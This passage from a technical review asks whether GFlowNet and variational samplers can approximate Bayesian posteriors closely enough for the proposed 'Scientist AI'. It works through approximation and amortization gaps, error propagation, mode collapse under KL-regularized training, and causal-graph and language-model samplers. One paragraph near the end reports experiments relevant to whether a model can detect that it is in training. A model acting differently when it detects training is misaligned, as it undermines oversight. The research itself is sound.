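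Atanackovic and Bengio also tested whether structure matters by shuffling the rewards among the graphs and measuring how quickly a network could fit them. Training error fell steadily with the original rewards, but with shuffled rewards it stayed flat for a long time before falling, a sign that the network was memorizing the graphs one by one. The policy for shuffled rewards was still easier to fit than random numbers, because the rules for building graphs gave it some structure. These results support the optimistic case for structured rewards and also suggest why a network would have no advantage in finding the theory hidden among N.

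A third experiment shows a problem with off-policy training, which all the exploration methods use. Atanackovic and Bengio chose graphs by several different rules and trained GFlowNets on trajectories leading to them. On the two harder rewards, the samplers often gave graphs badly wrong probabilities, even when training covered every graph. Yet the same networks predicted the rewards of unseen graphs reasonably well. A network can apparently learn to recognize good hypotheses, even unseen ones, without sampling them in the right proportions. The problem depends on the task, since off-policy training worked adequately on their grids and sequences and was by far the best method in the earlier tests on small causal graphs.

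The training set also contained many graphs similar to the held-out ones. A missing mode is a harder test, because the training set may contain nothing like it. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this test by evaluating samplers on objects that take more construction steps than any in training. Evidence that a sampler trained on some modes reliably finds distant ones, in a space too large to enumerate, would be more relevant still.

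Whether Scientist AI's training finds an important missing theory, D, depends largely on how D relates to the theories already found, A, B and C. If D combines statements that appear in those theories, a network that has learned the value of those statements may well propose it. If D instead depends on a statement that no successful theory has used, the network will probably assign that statement a negligible probability. Training would then find D only by chance, and that chance shrinks as the number of alternatives grows.

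## Bias from limited networks and limited training

A sampler that has found every mode can still give the modes the wrong probabilities. Its network may be unable to represent the posterior, or training may stop before the probabilities are correct. The unnormalized weights used as training targets can also contain errors, which the sampler then learns to reproduce.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

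Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the error of amortized inference into two parts. Let Q be the distribution that the network returns for a query, and Q* the best distribution for that query in the family the network can choose from. Then

log Z − ELBO(Q) = [log Z − ELBO(Q*)] + [ELBO(Q*) − ELBO(Q)]

The left side is the reverse KL divergence between the network's output distribution and the posterior. The first bracket is the approximation gap, the error that remains even with the best fit of the family to this one query. The second is the amortization gap, the extra error from using one network for all queries.

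A small example shows an approximation gap in isolation. Take a posterior over two variables that is a single Gaussian peak, where each variable has variance 1 and their correlation ρ is 0.9. Suppose the family contains only factorized Gaussians, which treat the variables as independent. For a factorized Gaussian with the correct means and variances v₁ and v₂,

KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ [ (v₁ + v₂) / (1 − ρ²) − 2 − log v₁ − log v₂ + log(1 − ρ²) ]

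Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = 1 − ρ² = 0.19, and v₂ has the same value. This is the variance that one variable would have if we knew the other, so the fit leaves out most of the uncertainty about both. The fit's 95 per cent interval for either variable contains the true value only about 61 per cent of the time. The posterior gives a probability of 2.3 per cent to a value more than 2 above the mean, while the fit gives about 2 in a million. These errors occur even though training has converged and the posterior has only one mode.

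Forward KL gives each variable its correct variance of 1 but still leaves out the correlation. The difference between the two variables then has a variance of 2 instead of 0.2, so many of the draws combine values that are very unlikely together under the posterior.

### Measuring the gaps

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders with 50 hidden variables. A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which generates an image from hidden variables, and an encoder, which maps an image to an approximate posterior over the hidden variables that produced it. In one version the approximate posterior was a factorized Gaussian, and in the other it came from a more flexible family that passes Gaussian noise through further neural networks.

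To find Q*, they discarded the encoder's output for each image and optimized the distribution for that image alone. They estimated log Z with two sampling methods that both give lower bounds, and kept the higher value. The table gives the average gaps per training image in nats (units of the natural logarithm), from 1,000 images for the first two datasets and 100 for the third.

| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
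|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (colour photographs) | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

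The amortization gap is larger than the approximation gap on the harder datasets, and it accounts for most of the error on the photographs. If the optimization for single images also stopped early, the true amortization gaps are larger than the measured ones.

Widening the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500 cut the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 with the Gaussian family. A richer family can also reduce this gap, because its extra parameters give the encoder more capacity. In another test, Cremer and colleagues kept one trained decoder fixed, so that the posteriors stayed the same, and trained new encoders without hidden layers. Replacing the Gaussian with a flexible family lowered the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 and the amortization gap from 43.22 to 12.86, so most of the benefit came from giving a weak encoder more capacity.

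These figures are for images the encoder was trained on. On new images, the larger encoder did markedly worse than the flexible family because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason, although doing so widens the gap on the training data. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to refine the network's first answer to each query with further optimization. Refinement reduces the amortization gap but requires some of the computation that amortization saved.

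Missing data can cause an amortization gap, as can limited capacity. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) applies the same decomposition to models of sequences, where many inference networks receive only part of the data that the posterior depends on. Such a network must give the same answer to queries that differ only in the missing part. Suppose two such queries are equally common, and theory D has a posterior probability of 0.9 in one and 0.001 in the other. Forward KL leads to the average, 0.45, which is the correct answer for someone who can't tell the queries apart. Reverse KL leads to the normalized geometric mean of the two posteriors, in which D has a probability of only 0.09.

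### How an early error spreads

A GFlowNet makes its choices in sequence, so an error in an early choice affects every hypothesis built from it. In the four-theory example, the first choice is between the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, with flows of 17 and 3. Suppose the network overestimates the second flow as 6 but still chooses within each pair with the correct probabilities. This one error changes the probabilities of all four theories, to 0.52 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.17 for C and 0.09 for D.

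da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, derive general limits for this kind of error. If an excess flow δ enters a branch of a network that was balanced with total flow Z, the resulting total variation distance satisfies

δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − posterior probability of the branch) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − smallest posterior probability in the branch)

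The lower limit applies when the later choices divide the excess in the correct proportions, and the upper limit applies when all of it reaches the least probable hypothesis. For the doubled flow, with δ = 3 and Z = 20, the limits are 0.111 and 0.124. Doubling only the flow into D, one step later, gives 0.045. The same relative error usually causes more bias early in construction because more flow passes through the early steps.

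Small errors also compound. If a network gives 5 per cent too little probability to each of the 20 steps that lead to a theory, it draws the theory with 36 per cent of the correct probability. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, put this in terms of the loss. If the trajectory-balance loss is at most c² on every trajectory, the learned Z_θ is within a factor eᶜ of the true one. Every hypothesis then has at least e⁻²ᶜ times its posterior probability, which implies

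TV ≤ 1 − e⁻²ᶜ

With c = 0.1, the bound is 0.18. If the detailed-balance loss of each step is instead at most c², the errors can add up over L steps and the bound becomes 1 − e⁻²ᴸᶜ. For 20 steps and the same c, the bound is 0.98, which is almost no guarantee.

The standard detailed-balance loss weights every step equally. da Silva and colleagues tried dividing each step's loss by the number of finished objects still reachable after it. This sped up convergence for evolutionary trees and sets, but made little difference for sequences and grids. The weighting reduces the influence of the early steps, which had dominated the loss on the two tasks that improved. Errors in early steps can do the most damage, but the correct flows for those steps depend on the later ones. The researchers describe their choice of weighting as heuristic.

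### Proportions in the middle of training

Whitammer and colleagues explain that local losses correct the late steps first, because training has to visit each earlier state in turn. For example, if a sampler has learned A, B and C correctly and training with detailed balance then finds D, the loss corrects the late steps before the earlier ones.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training finds D | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
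| After it corrects the choice between C and D | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After it also corrects the first choice | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If training stops at the second row, it has found every theory, but C is further from its correct probability than it was before.

Trajectory balance updates all the steps at once but can still distribute credit badly among them. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* shows that it can give too little flow to a partial structure that many high-reward objects share. The paper's backward policy gives such structures more credit, but it identifies them only from the rewards seen so far in training. Similarly, *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) attributes collapsed openings and a length bias in language models fine-tuned as GFlowNets partly to weak credit for the first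 words.

Some attempts to speed up credit assignment introduce another bias. Forward-looking GFlowNets, for instance, give a partial reward at each step. Da Silva and colleagues prove that these methods lose their guarantee unless the implementation sets the flow into each finished object equal to its reward. Without this constraint, the loss can be zero everywhere while the sampler draws h in proportion to R(h) multiplied by a factor that training does not determine. The researchers have reason to believe that some published experiments omitted the constraint.

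In off-policy training, a wrong estimate of the normalizing constant distorts the proportions in which the sampler draws theories. Suppose training visits the four theories equally often while Z_θ stays at a wrong value. Then Z_θ × Q(h) = R(h) can't hold for all four, because the probabilities Q(h) have to add up to one. Minimizing the loss gives a compromise among the four equations.

| Z_θ (true value 20) | A | B | C | D |
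|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the estimate Z_θ is too low, it flattens the distribution, and if it is too high, it gives the most probable theory too much probability. The probabilities don't all change by the same factor because the loss depends on the logarithm of the error, and adding a given amount of probability to A changes the logarithm of its probability less than adding the same amount to D. In normal training Z_θ also adjusts, so the distortion fades. For a conditional sampler, which needs a separate Z_θ(x) for every query, it may persist on queries that seldom appear in training.

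### Distributions that a network cannot represent

Some networks can't represent the correct policy. When the hypotheses are graphs, researchers often use graph neural networks, which compute a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings match at every round get identical numbers. If the endpoints of one possible edge have the same numbers as the endpoints of another, a policy based on these numbers must give both edges the same probability of being added, even when one leads to a much better graph.

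da Silva and colleagues tested this with graphs of eight unlabelled nodes, each with three neighbours, so that all the nodes looked alike to the network. Adding one edge produced either of two structurally different graphs, with rewards 0.1 and 0.9. The sampler drew each of them half the time throughout training, an error of 0.4 on both.

Under trajectory balance, only Z_θ is left to learn in this example. It would settle at 0.6 instead of the correct 1, with a loss of about 1.2 on each graph. The loss would then stop falling because the average gradient is zero, so a flat loss curve is not evidence that the sampler has reached the posterior.

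The limitation depends on the type of graph. da Silva and colleagues prove that the same networks can approximate any distribution over trees when construction adds one edge at a time to a single growing tree. They also propose a policy that takes as input the graph each action would produce, and it learned the 0.1 and 0.9 targets accurately. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) breaks the symmetry by giving every node a random number. With high probability, some network given these numbers can approximate any target distribution over graphs built edge by edge as closely as desired, but the proof doesn't show that training will find that network. The problem should be milder when nodes have names, as the variables of a causal model usually do, because the network can then tell them apart.

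### Convergence rates and the error that remains

Recent theory estimates how quickly training approaches the target and where it stops. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* starts from the average trajectory-balance loss:

KL(Q ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ c × √(coverage factor × average loss)

Here c is the total difference between the sampler's probabilities for trajectories and the correct ones, and is at most 2. The coverage factor is large if training seldom visits the trajectories that account for most of this difference. For the earlier sampler that draws D once in a million, the left side is 0.54. On-policy training gives an average loss of 0.003 but a bound of 3.7, because the coverage factor is 500,000. If training visited the four theories equally often, the average loss for the same sampler would rise to 29, but the bound would tighten to 0.77. A low average loss is therefore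 informative only together with the coverage factor, which nobody can compute without knowing the posterior.

The paper then shows that after T updates, under several further assumptions, the expected value of the left side is at most

C × ε + C / √T

Training shrinks only the second term, and halving that term takes about four times as many updates. ε measures the part of the error that no small change to the parameters can reduce, and that therefore doesn't affect the gradient. In the two-graph example, all of the error that remains once Z_θ has settled at 0.6 is of this kind. ε is zero for a table with a separate parameter for every choice, but it is generally unknown for a neural network. The paper says that its assumptions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

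*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* gives an upper bound on the number of training trajectories needed for a total variation distance of ε. (Here ε is the chosen accuracy.) It grows in proportion to

number of states × trajectory length × log(number of states) / ε²

The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the hypotheses, so for realistic theories the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. A network that generalizes well may need far fewer trajectories. The paper also gives convergence rates of 1/√T for flow matching and 1/T^(1/3) for detailed balance, but these are rates for the squared gradient, which can be zero even when the distribution is wrong. According to *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, the losses in this analysis also differ from the squared log ratios that researchers use in practice, so the rates don't apply directly to those losses.

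### Theories that are costly to compute with

The errors described so far occur when the sampler fails to match correct weights R(h). In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, the weights can also be wrong, because a neural network may have to estimate the likelihood of a theory that leaves many variables unstated. These estimates tend to be too low for theories that need a lot of computation, so those theories get too little posterior probability.

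The ELBO shows how such a bias can arise. If a program uses it to estimate a theory's log likelihood, the estimate falls short by the inference gap for the unstated variables under that theory:

estimated weight = R(h) × e^(−gap)

Theories with complicated posteriors over their unstated variables tend to have larger gaps. Suppose A is such a theory, with a gap of 3 nats, while the other three have none. A's weight then falls from 12 to 0.6 and its posterior probability from 0.60 to 0.07. B rises to 0.58, C to 0.23 and D to 0.12.

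More data can make this bias worse. Suppose the true theory fits each observation 0.05 nats better than a rival that needs less computation. The rival's likelihood is estimated accurately, but the true theory's is underestimated by 0.1 nats per observation. After 200 observations, the odds of the true theory over the rival should have risen by a factor of about 22,000, but the estimates lower them by the same factor. Only better inference, which usually takes more computation, removes the error.

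Bengio and colleagues regard the bias as useful regularization, a pressure towards simpler solutions that improves predictions. As their comparison with chemistry illustrates, a theory is of little use to a system that can't work out what the theory implies. Giving such a theory weight might well make the network's answers worse, because the network can only guess at the consequences.

The autoencoder experiments support this view to some extent. When Cremer and colleagues trained a decoder with the factorized Gaussian, its posteriors came out close to factorized Gaussians. On MNIST, the best such Gaussian was 1.43 nats from the posterior, compared with 24.6 nats for a decoder trained with the flexible family. Training had favoured models that were easy to do inference with. The Gaussian-trained model still fitted the digits only slightly worse than the other model, by less than 1 nat per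 image, and it fitted the clothing about equally well and the photographs better.

But those decoders had many models available that fit the images about equally well, while a scientific question may have one true theory and no equivalent that is easier to compute. An easier theory may match the true one on all the data collected so far but differ on the new case someone asks about, and the system would then wrongly discount the true theory. The bias also partly overrides the chosen prior. Because that prior penalizes a theory's length but not its computing time, a short theory with a long computation should start with an advantage. The estimated likelihood can offset this advantage by an amount that depends on the network, so two systems with the same prior and data could assign the highest probability to different theories.

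The training loss doesn't reveal this error, because it compares the sampler with the estimated weights. Detecting it requires an independent estimate of the likelihood. Cremer and colleagues checked their estimates on data simulated from their own models, where the true hidden variables are known, so they could compute an upper bound as well as a lower one. The two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats on the simpler images and 1 nat on the photographs. Each estimate took 100 chains with 10,000 intermediate steps. A similar check would take the most computation for the theories where it is most needed.

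## Samplers over causal graphs and text

Scientist AI would need samplers over causal models and over statements in ordinary language, and researchers have trained samplers on small versions of both. For causal graphs with five variables, they can compute the exact posterior, and the best samplers come close to it. For text, they have mostly measured how often the final answer is right, and a sampler can score well on that while still being far from its target distribution.

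### Building a graph one arrow at a time

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that its arrows never form a loop. Each arrow runs from a variable to one that depends on it directly. With experimental data or further assumptions, the arrows can represent cause and effect. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet, which they call DAG-GFlowNet, to sample such graphs in proportion to their posterior probability.

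DAG-GFlowNet starts with d variables and no arrows between them. At each step, the network either stops or adds one arrow. The program rules out arrows that the graph already contains and arrows that would close a loop. If A leads to B and B leads to C, for example, the network can't add an arrow from C to A. DAG-GFlowNet therefore never samples a graph with a loop. DiBS, one of the methods it was compared with, only discourages loops, and 1.5 per cent of the graphs it sampled contained one. To avoid searching for loops at every step, DAG-GFlowNet keeps a record of which variables lead to which others, and updating it after a new arrow takes about d² operations.

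The reward is the prior probability of the graph times its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the strengths that the dependences might have. For linear relationships with Gaussian noise, and for discrete variables with suitable priors, a formula gives this average exactly. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Adding an arrow from A to C changes only C's term:

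log R(new graph) − log R(old graph) = score(C | old parents and A) − score(C | old parents)

The loss needs only this difference because every partly built graph is also a complete hypothesis with its own reward. Scoring a step therefore takes very little computation. Few realistic theories have likelihoods that split up this way.

### Comparison with exact posteriors

Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to score them all. Deleu and colleagues simulated 100 observations from each of 20 random networks and computed the exact posterior for each dataset. The probabilities of every arrow and directed path under the sampler correlated strongly with those under the exact posterior.

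Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, extended the method to the strengths and shapes of the dependences. Their network, JSP-GFN, draws the parameters after it stops adding arrows. The reward uses the likelihood for those parameters, which avoids averaging over them and lets each dependence be a small neural network. On 20 datasets with five variables and linear dependences, they measured how far each method's arrow probabilities were from the exact ones.

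| Method | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for the graph, variational fit for parameters) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| Graph search on resampled data (B-GES) | 0.263 | 0.635 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC (Metropolis–Hastings) | 0.357 | 0.067 |

JSP-GFN's typical error is about two percentage points. The near-zero correlation for MCMC is probably weak evidence of how MCMC performs on graphs alone, since these chains had to move between graphs with different numbers of parameters, which is much harder.

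A sampler can get the probability of every arrow right and still draw the wrong graphs. Suppose the posterior puts probability one half on C depending only on A and one half on C depending only on B. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability one half matches both arrow probabilities. But half of its graphs contain both arrows or neither, and those graphs have probability zero under the posterior, so the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the posterior is 0.5.

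In the experiments of Whitammer and colleagues, off-policy trajectory balance also did well on a stricter test, which compares the probabilities of whole graphs. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, measures graph samplers by their Jensen–Shannon divergence from an exact posterior. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* reports both this divergence and total variation distance, again for five variables. The evidence that samplers can match an exact posterior over graphs is good, but it comes from a space small enough for an ordinary computer to list every graph.

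### Larger graphs

*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes* gives the number of possible graphs as about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables and 2 × 10³⁵ for fifteen. Beyond about five variables, researchers usually compare the sampled graphs with the graph that generated the data. One measure counts the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. Deleu and colleagues found DAG-GFlowNet competitive on such measures with MCMC, variational methods and search on resampled data, at both 20 and 50 variables. Its results varied more with 50 variables, and they suggest this was partly because the network was underfitting.

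Comparing a sampler's output with the graph that generated the data is a poor substitute for comparing it with the posterior. With only 100 observations, the correct posterior spreads its probability over many graphs, most of them wrong, so a sampler can move closer to the generating graph while moving further from the posterior. *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) tested the usual measures and found that many don't correlate strongly with the quality of the posterior approximation. The correlation was weakest for small datasets, where a posterior is most useful.

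A dataset on eleven signalling proteins in human immune cells allows a better test, because dynamic programming can compute the exact posterior probability of each arrow without listing the graphs. Deleu and colleagues used 5,400 measurements from nine experimental conditions. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random arrow in the biologists' reference graph than to a random arrow outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The exact posterior scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet 0.700 and MCMC 0.665. A sampler with the exact arrow probabilities would also have scored 0.816, so DAG-GFlowNet was already well short of the posterior with eleven variables, though closer than MCMC by this measure.

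Symmetry provides another test that doesn't require the exact posterior. Without experiments, data can't distinguish between some graphs, such as two graphs that join the same pair of variables with arrows in opposite directions. The scoring formula for Gaussian data gives such equivalent graphs the same posterior probability, so a good sampler should draw them equally often. On 853 protein measurements without interventions, DAG-GFlowNet drew several graphs from the same group of equivalent graphs. Of the two variational samplers, DiBS never drew more than one graph from any group, and BCD Nets returned only two different graphs in 1,000 draws. Both variational samplers were therefore wrong, but drawing several equivalent graphs isn't enough to show that DAG-GFlowNet sampled the posterior correctly.

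### Why more data makes training harder

Deleu and colleagues found DAG-GFlowNet harder to train on larger datasets. If an arrow improves the fit by 0.05 nats per observation, adding it multiplies the graph's weight by about 150 with 100 observations and by about 10⁹¹ with 4,200. The network has to reproduce these ratios in its step probabilities. Rescaling the scores would make training easier but would change the target to a flattened version of the posterior.

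The same problem appears in the 2023 experiments of Deleu and colleagues. For an exact sampler, a plot of log probability against log reward is a straight line with a slope of one. JSP-GFN's slope was close to one on simulated networks with 20 variables, but not on 4,200 protein measurements, where the sampler gave its graphs too little probability. When the researchers kept only 100 of the measurements, the slope moved closer to one. They drew all the points in these plots from the sampler itself, so a slope near one shows accuracy only, in their words, "around the modes it captures".

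On new protein data, JSP-GFN's predictions were slightly worse than those of the better of two MCMC methods, with a negative log-likelihood of 26,790 against 25,780. On new data for 61 genes, they were much better, with about 265,000 against 1,073,000. Part of the remaining error arises because JSP-GFN draws the parameters of each dependence from a single Gaussian, whereas a dependence modelled by a neural network has many equivalent solutions that differ only in the order of the hidden units.

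Scientist AI would condition on as much data as its developers could collect. More data removes uncertainty about which theory is right but also makes the posterior harder to sample.

More recent work uses problems of similar size. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* tests its update rule on simulated networks with ten variables and on the protein data. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) improves the older approach with a faster MCMC sampler for graphs, so the baselines of 2022 and 2023 no longer show the best that MCMC can do. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) trains a network on many simulated datasets to predict the effect of an intervention directly, much as the Predictor in the 2026 Scientist AI design can answer a query without the Explainer. This avoids an intractable sum but gives users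 no graphs to inspect.

### Sampling the reasoning behind an answer

A language model generates text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can easily continue a text, but it has no direct way to sample what should come between a given beginning and a given end. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat this as posterior inference. Let x be a question, y its answer and z a string of reasoning that connects them. The unnormalized weight of z is

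R(z) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where a fixed language model supplies both factors. The first acts as a prior over reasoning and the second as a likelihood.

Hu and colleagues start the sampler as a copy of the language model and fine-tune it with a form of subtrajectory balance. A string has only one construction order, so every backward probability is one. The training strings come from the sampler, a flattened version of it, and a replay buffer. For a new question, the sampler draws several strings of reasoning, the fixed model gives an answer after each, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This is a rough version of averaging over theories. The split between the sampler and the fixed model also resembles the split between the Explainer and the Predictor in the 2026 Scientist AI design.

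"Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models" directly measures distance from the target only on a toy task, where a 6-billion-parameter model must generate a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's reverse KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, as high as if it drew from only three or four numbers. The paper's fine-tuning method lowered it to about 0.0001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximizing method, taught the model to produce valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed. If every valid number earns the same reward, the average PPO update does not favor one over another.

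The other experiments measure the quality of the output:

- **Filling in stories.** The sampler wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the results at 3.4 out of 5, against 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.4 for prompting and 4.3 for the original stories.
- **Classifying film reviews.** The sampler generated a short reason why a review was objective or subjective. With 20 labelled examples, accuracy was 81.1 per cent, compared with 69.1 for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7 against 87.7.
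- **Continuing a text.** For a flattened or sharpened distribution over whole sentences, adjusting the probability of each token separately gives the wrong result. The fine-tuned sampler found sentences with higher probability than standard search methods given the same number of samples, and they were more varied.

The largest improvement was in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract three to five numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 complete demonstrations, none with five numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

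| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 demonstrations | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning without demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The method depends heavily on the 50 demonstrations that the researchers placed in the replay buffer at the start. Without them (last row), training mostly failed to find good reasoning, so the sampler did worse than a simple prompt.

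### High accuracy far from the target

Hu and colleagues attribute the arithmetic results to distribution matching, which keeps the sampler from collapsing onto a single high-reward output as PPO did. The weights they report don't fit this explanation well. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the correct chain of calculations has a log weight of −11.72. PPO's output, which repeats the sum without using the calculator, has a log weight of −2.39. The difference of 9.33 means that an exact sampler would draw PPO's useless output about 11,000 times as often as the correct chain.

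Two other examples have ratios of about 900 and 2 million. Training also sharpened the target, which increases the imbalance. If these examples are typical, a sampler that had reached the training optimum would rarely produce correct reasoning. The trained sampler is 95 per cent accurate on the easiest problems, so it is probably far from its target. The likely reason is that the demonstrations kept training near the correct chains, and the sampler never gave the useless strings the full weight they have in the target.

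Partial convergence helped here, because the fixed language model supplied bad weights and a sampler that matched them more closely would have given worse answers. Task accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how close a sampler is to a posterior. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the knowledge in the language model, so errors in that knowledge and poor calibration carry over into the target.

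### Distribution matching at larger scale

Reinforcement learning has since become the standard way to train language models on mathematics and code, and several groups have replaced its objective with trajectory balance. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to draw answers in proportion to a target based on their reward, using a second network to estimate the normalizing constant for each prompt. On mathematics benchmarks it reports an average accuracy improvement of 10.0 per cent over GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, and 5.1 per cent over PPO. The paper also claims a lower KL divergence than GRPO, but a full check would require the exact distribution over all possible answers, which nobody can compute for long mathematical solutions.

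*GFlowRL* (2026) drops the second network because that network made training unstable when the main model was very large. It instead estimates the normalizing constant from the group of answers the model generates for each prompt. The model can still miss modes, because training on its own answers still follows the reverse-KL gradient on average.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) separates text generation from training so that both can run at once, to make training faster and more scalable. The training text then comes from older versions of the model, which trajectory balance permits because it works off-policy. Faster or more scalable training would not be evidence that the trained model is close to its target.

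### When the target itself has collapsed

Most reinforcement learning for language models maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient τ. If Q₀ is the original model and V(h) the reward for an output h, the best possible model is

Q*(h) = Q₀(h) × e^(V(h)/τ) / (normalizing constant)

If Q₀ is the prior, V is the log likelihood and τ = 1, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior and the objective is the ELBO. In ordinary training, the reward V is usually a score for correctness or human approval, and τ is often small.

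*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because Q* gives a nonzero probability to every output the original model can produce. But that probability can be negligible. If the priors in the four-theory example are equal, the likelihoods of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 12 : 5 : 2 : 1. Setting τ to 0.5 squares these ratios and lowers the probability of D from 0.05 to 0.006. Setting it to 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which gives A a probability of 0.9998 and D a probability of about 1 in 60 billion.

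If two outputs earn the same reward, training to the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the original model, whatever the value of τ. So if the original model strongly prefers one of two correct solutions, the trained model will too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues take this side of the dispute in the title of their 2026 conference paper, "KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse", cited in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

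*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the objective, maximizing average reward, creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so it needs careful tuning to work. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Common outcomes then lose their advantage, and a model at the optimum samples outcomes in proportion to their reward.

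A short calculation shows how this works. The average of r(o) / Q(o) over the model's own draws is just the sum of all the rewards, which doesn't depend on the model. A useful update therefore has to hold the divisor fixed. The average update is then

Σ r(o) × ∇ log Q(o)

which is the forward-KL update for a target proportional to the reward. In practice, an outcome the model almost never draws will contribute nothing for a long time and then produce one very large update.

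These analyses describe the optimum of training, which is a separate issue from how far a partially converged network falls short of it. A reward-tuned language model may give similar answers because its training stopped too early or because it reached an optimum with little variety. More computing power would help only in the first case. A Scientist AI developer training the Explainer with standard reinforcement learning would have to make sure that the reward and τ specify the intended posterior before measuring how close the network had come to it.

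### The distance to Scientist AI

The samplers with the best evidence of accuracy work on the hypotheses that are smallest and take the least compute. Hu and colleagues limited the reasoning to five tokens for the film reviews and twenty for arithmetic. The counts for text below assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A sampler also has to learn that most of the possible strings are meaningless.

| Hypotheses | Number of possibilities | Cost of computing one weight |
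|---|---|---|
| Graphs with 5 variables | 29,281 | A formula |
| Graphs with 15 variables | 2 × 10³⁵ | A formula |
| Strings of 5 tokens | 3 × 10²³ | One pass through a language model |
| Theories of 1,000 tokens | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | Many passes, over all the relevant data |

The last column may show the more serious obstacle. In the arithmetic experiment, training drew roughly half a million strings, and each string's weight depended on only one question and answer. A theory about the world has to explain a large body of data. Comparing half a million theories with a million documents each would take 500 billion passes through the language model. Deleu and colleagues show that JSP-GFN can estimate the log weight from a random part of the data, which reduces the computation but adds noise to the training signal. For theories in ordinary language, the likelihood is also only a language model's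 estimate, and the arithmetic example shows how wrong that can be.

None of these systems both samples open-ended theories in natural language and has had its samples checked against a known posterior. The graph samplers have passed such checks, but their theories are lists of arrows among a few named variables. The text samplers work with natural language, but their only check against an exact target used random integers.

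The published work of LawZero, the organization behind Scientist AI, doesn't fill this gap. Its research page lists three papers. Two argue for the proposal, and the third reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activations or added noise to them while it processed a sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. These experiments are relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but they don't test posterior sampling. The page lists no trained Predictor, Explainer or world model, although LawZero may have unpublished prototypes.

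## Detecting and repairing an incomplete posterior

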